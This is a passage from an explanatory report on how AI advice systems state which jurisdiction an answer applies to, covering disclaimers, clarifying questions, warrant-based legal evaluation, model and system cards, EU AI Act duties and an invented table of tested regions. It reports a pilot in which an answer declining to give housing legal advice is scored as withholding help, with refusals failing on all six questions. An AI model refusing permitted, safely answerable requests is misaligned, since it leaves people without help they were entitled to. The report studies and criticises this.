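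Efforts to reduce caveats may also work against scope statements. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". People find needless caveats annoying, and a user in Los Angeles may see "In California" as one. A developer that removes caveats in response to user feedback should check separately that its models still name the place when the answer depends on it.

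*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. It allows for more specific guidelines, such as where to draw the line on legal and medical advice. Yuval Shany criticizes its account of those guidelines as very brief and abstract (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI). An outsider may therefore be unable to tell from the constitution alone how Anthropic wants Claude to answer a deposit question that gives no location.

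### Tests of models and tests of people

Several studies have tested whether a model's answer contains a question, a disclaimer or a scope statement. Including one doesn't guarantee that any user is better off. Researchers can also test whether people notice it and act differently as a result.

Ceron and colleagues measured disclaimers as well as American framing. A smaller model judged whether answers that gave guidance included suitable disclaimers and suggestions to consult a professional. About 16% of answers failed this test without web search and 14% with it. The failure rate was 21% for answers to questions that asked for advice, comparison or judgment, which people are most likely to act on, and 7% for answers to factual questions.

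Ceron and colleagues call this measure overreliance, but it describes the text of the answers, not how much anyone relied on them. They acknowledge that the measure reflects a choice of values, and that other people might give more weight to a user's autonomy than to protective disclaimers.

Their test for American framing also passes two kinds of answer that would help a Sydney tenant to different degrees. "In the United States, the deadline varies by state" passes because it names the country. An answer that gives American rules and then suggests checking local ones can also pass. A tenant who reads the first answer learns that the rules are for another country, but one who reads the second could still think the Australian rule is the same.

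Wang and Suresh also measured what models wrote rather than what users did, but they cite two reports from outside research. In one, Canadian accountants described correcting AI-generated tax guidance that had applied American rules to their clients. The other, a guide to British employment disputes, warns that chatbots use the wrong country's law and miss tribunal deadlines.

These reports suggest that some people act on such answers, but they don't show how often. The accountants' cases include only mistakes that somebody caught. Wang and Suresh's summary doesn't mention whether the answers named a country, so the cases can't show whether a scope statement would have prevented the mistakes.

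The closest evidence about readers in the work discussed here is the experiment by Rathi and colleagues. People relied less on hedged answers than on strongly worded ones, which suggests that wording can change behaviour. But a scope statement requires readers to compare the named place with their own. They might do this better than they interpret a hedge, because they usually know where they live. They might also skip the place name and look only for the number they wanted.

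Web search could make a mismatch harder to notice. Ceron and colleagues cite research showing that people trust answers more when they come with a search. A link to a California government page is good evidence for the 21-day rule, but a tenant in Sydney could take it as evidence that the answer applies to them.

Researchers could test this directly by giving Sydney tenants different versions of the Californian answer: one with no place name, one with a generic disclaimer, one beginning "In California", and one that first asks where they live. They would record whether each tenant noticed the mismatch and what the tenant did next, such as asking again or writing to the landlord. Tenants in California would need to see the same versions, to show whether any of them made people doubt a correct answer. With 200 Sydney tenants per version, the researchers could estimate the share who noticed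 to within about five percentage points and compare it with the 83% needed in the example.

Wang and Suresh call for user studies of this kind that also measure how much effort each approach demands. The rule for asking depends on that effort, and the burden of 1 is only an assumption. The actual burden may vary between users, since some may answer the question in two seconds and others may close the window.

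### Objections to warnings and labels

People may stop reading a warning that they see every time. ChatGPT displays a general notice to check important facts, which OpenAI describes as independent of what the model writes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, a tenant in Sydney can't learn from it that an answer is based on California law.

Readers are less likely to ignore a scope statement, because it changes with the answer and is part of the sentence they want to read. But it could lose its value if models used it everywhere. "In California, pay off the debt with the higher interest rate first" names a place that doesn't affect the advice. A model should name a place only when a different place would change the answer.

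A generic disclaimer also leaves the research to the user. "Laws vary, so check your local rules" is true, but the tenant still has to find out which government makes the rule, where the rule is published and whether the page is current. Wang and Suresh point out that newcomers to a country are the least prepared to do this. Advice to see a lawyer may not help either. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) cites a survey by the Legal Services Corporation, an American funder of legal aid, in which low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

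Clarifying questions can create the same difficulty. A newcomer may not know what "Which jurisdiction applies to your tenancy?" means but can answer "Which city do you rent in?" The model can then work out whether the city, the state or the country makes the rule.

The most serious objection to scope statements is that they can sound confident and be wrong, and naming the tenant's own state can make a false deadline more convincing. They can also be too broad. "In Australia" would be wrong for a rule that only one state has, and "In New South Wales" could mislead a tenant with an unpaid Rentstart loan.

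Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example in which an answer names the right country and court but is still wrong. Someone who has lost a federal civil case in the United States asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The usual deadline is 30 days, and a model could correctly cite the rule that sets it. But this person's opponent was the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the deadline is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. "In US federal courts, you have 30 days" would make them think the deadline was a month earlier than it is. A complete scope statement would therefore also say which people or cases the rule covers.

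### Judging legal answers by their warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that to catch such errors, evaluators should check whether the law supports each important claim in the user's situation. They call this support the claim's warrant. An evaluator who checks only that a cited rule exists and is on topic would pass the 30-day answer.

They define warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, a legal authority *a* such as a statute, and a context *k*. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court or agency, the date and the stage of the case. A claim is warranted when its authority

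- exists
- supports what the claim states
- applies in that context
- is current on that date
- has the legal status that the answer gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for example, doesn't appear as binding law.

The evaluator checks only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does, such as "Your landlord has 21 days." A statement like "Deadlines vary" usually doesn't qualify.

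The proposal separately scores how the system responds when it lacks grounds for a full answer. The system can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain or correct a false premise, and a good reply can combine several of these. This makes the proposal useful for questions that don't state a location, because a reply that asks for one can earn credit. That reply would count as wrong under an ordinary answer key with a single correct deadline.

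To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each. In one question, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim, without saying where they live.

| Answer | Claims warranted? | Good response? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 30 days as the general deadline | No | No |
| Declines to give legal advice about housing | Yes | No |
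| Explains that the deadline depends on the place and other facts, offers to describe the usual steps, and asks for the location and the date of notice | Yes | Yes |

The refusal contains nothing false, but it fails because it withholds help the system could safely give. Refusals failed the response test on all six questions. According to the labels Taranukhin and Shwartz published, all 18 answers passed the checks for real and relevant sources, but only seven were good responses.

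That gap doesn't show how often commercial systems fail, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers themselves to illustrate particular mistakes. They present the exercise only as evidence that evaluators can apply the labels, and they don't report how often independent lawyers would choose the same labels.

The scoring would also penalize an answer that asks a good question but still overclaims. "Where do you live? You generally have 30 days" would get little or no credit for its response, because a tenant might act on the deadline before replying. For high-risk matters such as deadlines and eligibility, an answer that presents an unsupported claim as settled law scores zero for its response.

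An overall error rate gives more weight to claims that could do more harm:

weighted error = total weight of unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims / total weight of all consequential claims.

Suppose an answer contains a supported claim with a weight of 1 and an unsupported deadline with a weight of 4. Half its claims are unsupported, but its weighted error is 4/5, or 80%. Lawyers and the test's designers would have to set the weights in advance, because different weights could change which system looks safer.

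For each answer, the evaluation would produce what Taranukhin and Shwartz call a warrant card, a record of the assumed context, the claims, their sources and how well each source supports its claim. A public service could turn the card into a few plain sentences. For the deposit question, these might be: "This is for New South Wales. The 14-day limit comes from the state government's website. If you have a Rentstart loan, part of the bond may go back to the state." The tenant can then see what the system assumed and which exception to check, which a generic disclaimer wouldn't show.

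Such records take a lot of work. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would need 125 to 250 hours of experts' time. A language model could save some of that time by proposing the labels, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it is evaluating, so lawyers would still have to confirm the high-risk labels. Laws also change, so each question needs a date and a saved copy of its sources.

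None of the three answers to the heating question assumes a place and names it, so the pilot doesn't directly show how "In California, it's 21 days" would score. In the closest case, another appeal question, an approved answer gives the deadline as 30 days if no federal party is involved. By the same logic, "If you rent in California, it's 21 days" should count as warranted. It would still be the wrong rule to give a tenant known to live in Sydney, where the Californian statute doesn't apply.

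## Documentation: stating tested regions and populations for a whole system

A tenant in Sydney can learn from a scope statement which place an answer applies to, but not how often the system is wrong about that place. Measuring that requires checking many answers. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) can do this and publish where it tested, on whom, and how often the system was wrong.

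### What ecologists report

Zurell, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *A standard protocol for reporting species distribution models*, proposed a checklist called ODMAP, after its five sections: overview, data, model, assessment and prediction. Authors first choose one of three purposes. They may want to explain what limits a species, to map it in the region and period their data come from, or to transfer the model to another region or period. Among other things, they then report

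- the location and boundaries of the study area
- the number of records for each species, and possible errors and biases in them
- performance on the training data, on data used to choose between models, and on independent test data
- for a transfer, how they measured novel conditions in the new region and how their maps treat them.

Authors also state their assumptions, such as that the species keeps the same niche everywhere, so readers know what the prediction depends on.

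ODMAP is a standard for reporting rather than quality, so a model can fail badly and still have complete documentation. Its main checklist has entries for performance on each dataset rather than in each region. In *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, averaging each model's scores from its home quadrant and the opposite one would have hidden many of the models that did worse than chance in the opposite quadrant. A version of ODMAP for advice systems would need a separate error figure for each region.

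Zurell and colleagues cite an assessment that compared 400 randomly chosen studies with best-practice standards and found 46% deficient in at least one aspect. A checklist may help. Researchers who simulate individual animals or people have had a similar protocol since 2006. A review of its first five years found that it made studies more transparent and encouraged more rigorous models, though the protocol's lead author also led the review.

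Refusing undocumented results is a stronger incentive. The International Union for Conservation of Nature has preliminary standards for distribution models used to assess how threatened a species is, and assessors can't use a study's results if it doesn't adequately meet them. A public agency could likewise refuse to buy an advice system that has no test results for the agency's region.

### Maps with blank areas

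Mapmakers can also show the limits on the map itself by leaving places outside the area of applicability blank or shading them differently. Readers can then see, without looking up the methods, where the model has no sound basis for a prediction.

It is unclear how often published maps do this. Schumacher and colleagues, who develop these methods, wrote in December 2025 that people who present and discuss such maps rarely consider the lack of data in certain environments, but this is their judgement rather than a count. They also cite three publications from 2020 to 2022 that limit predictions in other ways: an extrapolation index, distance from the training sites, and a boundary drawn around all the training values.

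The drawback of a mask is that it removes predictions from the places with the least data, which on global maps tend to lie outside well-surveyed regions such as Europe. An accurate list of where an advice system has been tested would probably have similar gaps. People in the missing places might conclude that the system isn't for them, but hiding the gaps wouldn't make the advice any better.

### Model cards and system cards

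In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues made a comparable proposal for AI. They suggested that developers publish a short document with each model, listing its intended uses, unsuitable uses, and results for different groups of people. One of their examples, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates by age and gender.

Large developers publish longer documents, often called system cards, which mainly cover capabilities and safety tests. Those from 2025 include multilingual results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives separate scores for more than a dozen languages on a translated version of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro report averages across languages of 90.8% and 91.8% on a similar translated test.

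OpenAI's format is more useful because it would show which languages a model handles poorly. But all of these scores come from translated questions, some of which are about American law, so they don't measure local knowledge. A single score for Spanish also covers users in both Madrid and La Paz, so it would hide any difference between them.

For user groups, OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes familiar in the United States. BBQ doesn't measure whether pregnant patients or recent immigrants get less accurate advice than other people. A housing charity in Sydney would instead need the error rate on questions about New South Wales, the number of questions tested, and the groups of tenants those questions covered.

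### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation of this kind for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10(4), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data that developers use to train, validate and test such a system must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends people to use it, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. For a tool that assesses benefit claims, the geographical setting might be Portugal, the functional setting might be a first check before an official decides, and the behavioural setting might include how claimants describe their income.

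Article 42(1) makes it easier for providers to show compliance with Article 10(4). According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the law presumes that a system complies if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of use. A tool trained on German claims but tested on Portuguese ones would therefore probably not qualify. It is less clear how the presumption applies to a tool built on a general language model, because the tool's provider may not know how much Portuguese material the model was trained on.

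Both provisions concern data rather than results. A provider could use suitable Portuguese data and still have a system that makes more errors in Portugal than in Germany.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring a published error rate. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give performance for specific groups of people. The article doesn't mention regions here, but if the provider knows that accuracy falls in a particular country, that would surely count as a known circumstance. A provider that has never tested its system in a country has less to disclose, although it could often foresee that accuracy would fall there.

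These instructions are for deployers, the organizations that use the system, such as a benefits office. Claimants may never see them.

### Which advice systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, which include the rules on medical devices. Or its intended purpose can be on a closed list of uses. The list includes

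- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits
- scoring people's creditworthiness
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls
- assisting judicial authorities.

A chatbot that explains deposit rules to tenants doesn't seem to fit any of these, but a tool that helps an agency decide a benefit claim does. The European Commission notes that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a tool off the list. However, a provider can claim an exemption for some narrow or preparatory tasks if the tool doesn't profile people.

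The list therefore mostly covers systems that help institutions make decisions about people, not those that advise people directly. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft also excludes election chatbots that decline to give voting advice or that offer only neutral facts, such as how to register. So a chatbot that gave a voter another country's registration deadline could fall outside the high-risk rules.

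General-purpose systems are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

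None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Systems put on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

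Under the same amendments, when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, which could include poor results in particular countries. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. A separate rule may close part of that gap, because it requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information needed.

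### Medical software

Rules for medical software put more emphasis on the population. In the United States, a manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration again before making a major change to a device's intended use. A company extending a diagnostic program from adults to children would ordinarily have to show that it works in children, rather than rely on good results in adults.

American, Canadian and British regulators apply the same idea to machine learning in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021). Under its principles, test data should represent the intended patients, and manufacturers should tell users how the model performs for relevant subgroups. The American regulator can also approve a manufacturer's plan for making and testing future changes, so that not every update needs a new application.

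Companies that offer advice systems could follow a similar rule for places. Before advertising its tenancy chatbot in Victoria, a company would test the chatbot on Victorian questions, even if it already worked well in New South Wales. The company would repeat the tests after the law changed.

The comparison is limited because a diagnostic program has one purpose and a defined group of patients, while a general chatbot will answer a question about Victoria even if no one has advertised the chatbot there. Most general chatbots also don't go through a regulator before release.

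### A table of tested places

A provider could publish its results in a table like this one, which uses invented figures for a tenancy and employment chatbot. The last column shows the range of error rates compatible with each result, at 95% confidence.

| Place, topic and group | Questions checked | Wrong answers | Likely error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, tenancy | 400 | 20 (5%) | 3–8% |
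| New South Wales, employment | 100 | 8 (8%) | 4–15% |
| New South Wales, tenancy | 100 | 25 (25%) | 18–34% |
| New South Wales, tenants with a Rentstart loan | 20 | 8 (40%) | 22–61% |
| Victoria, tenancy | 0 | – | Unknown |

The number of questions matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the provider requires the chatbot to look things up unless the error rate is very likely below 10%. California meets that standard, but employment in New South Wales doesn't, because its true error rate could be as high as 15% even though only 8% of the answers were wrong. If the rate stayed at 8%, the provider would need to check about 900 questions to show that the true rate is very likely below 10%.

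Victoria has a row, even though nobody has tested the system there, because a reader might otherwise assume that the Australian results cover the whole country. The provider should also give the date of the tests, the version of the model and whether it could search the web, since a change to any of these can make the figures obsolete. The test questions should be a random sample from each place.

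The chatbot could use the table as it answers. It would identify the place and topic of a question, find the matching row and choose a reply:

- For a deposit in California, it states the rule and names the state.
- For a deposit in New South Wales, it looks up the state government's page first and links to it.
- For a tenant with a Rentstart loan, it also warns that its answers for this group are often wrong and refers them to the state agency.
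- For Victoria, it looks up the rule and says that nobody has tested its answers there.

This would spare most users from having to read the documentation, but only if the chatbot identifies the place correctly.

### Too many uses and places

The main objection to such documentation is that a general-purpose model has too many uses and places to cover. A table would need a row for every country, topic and group, and for each state or city in many countries. No company could fill it in, and new models would make parts of it obsolete within months.

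A large developer could produce a smaller table. Covering five topics in 50 places, with 100 questions per topic in each place, would need 25,000 questions. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for a legal benchmark works out to 30 to 60 minutes of expert time per question. At that rate, the table would take 12,500 to 25,000 hours, or about 6 to 13 people working full time for a year. Later versions could reuse the questions, though experts would have to check new answers and any laws that had changed.

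Providers would still have to choose which places to test. If they chose only by number of users, they would mostly test the countries where models already do best. A better rule would also weigh the harm a wrong answer could do, and reserve some tests for small countries and for groups with unusual needs.

Deployers can do some of the testing and documentation. A housing charity in Sydney, for example, needs results for only one state and a few kinds of tenant, and its staff can recognize a wrong answer. The developer of the underlying model could publish broad results by country, and the charity could add detailed local ones. But small organizations may lack the money for this, and when a tenant asks a general chatbot directly, there is no separate deployer to do the local testing.

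The objection is therefore a good reason to accept an incomplete table, but not to go without one. Ecologists don't survey every valley before they publish a map, and under ODMAP they only have to report where their data come from and how they handled the rest. A developer that can't test tenancy advice in 150 countries can still list the 50 where it has tested it and mark the others as untested.
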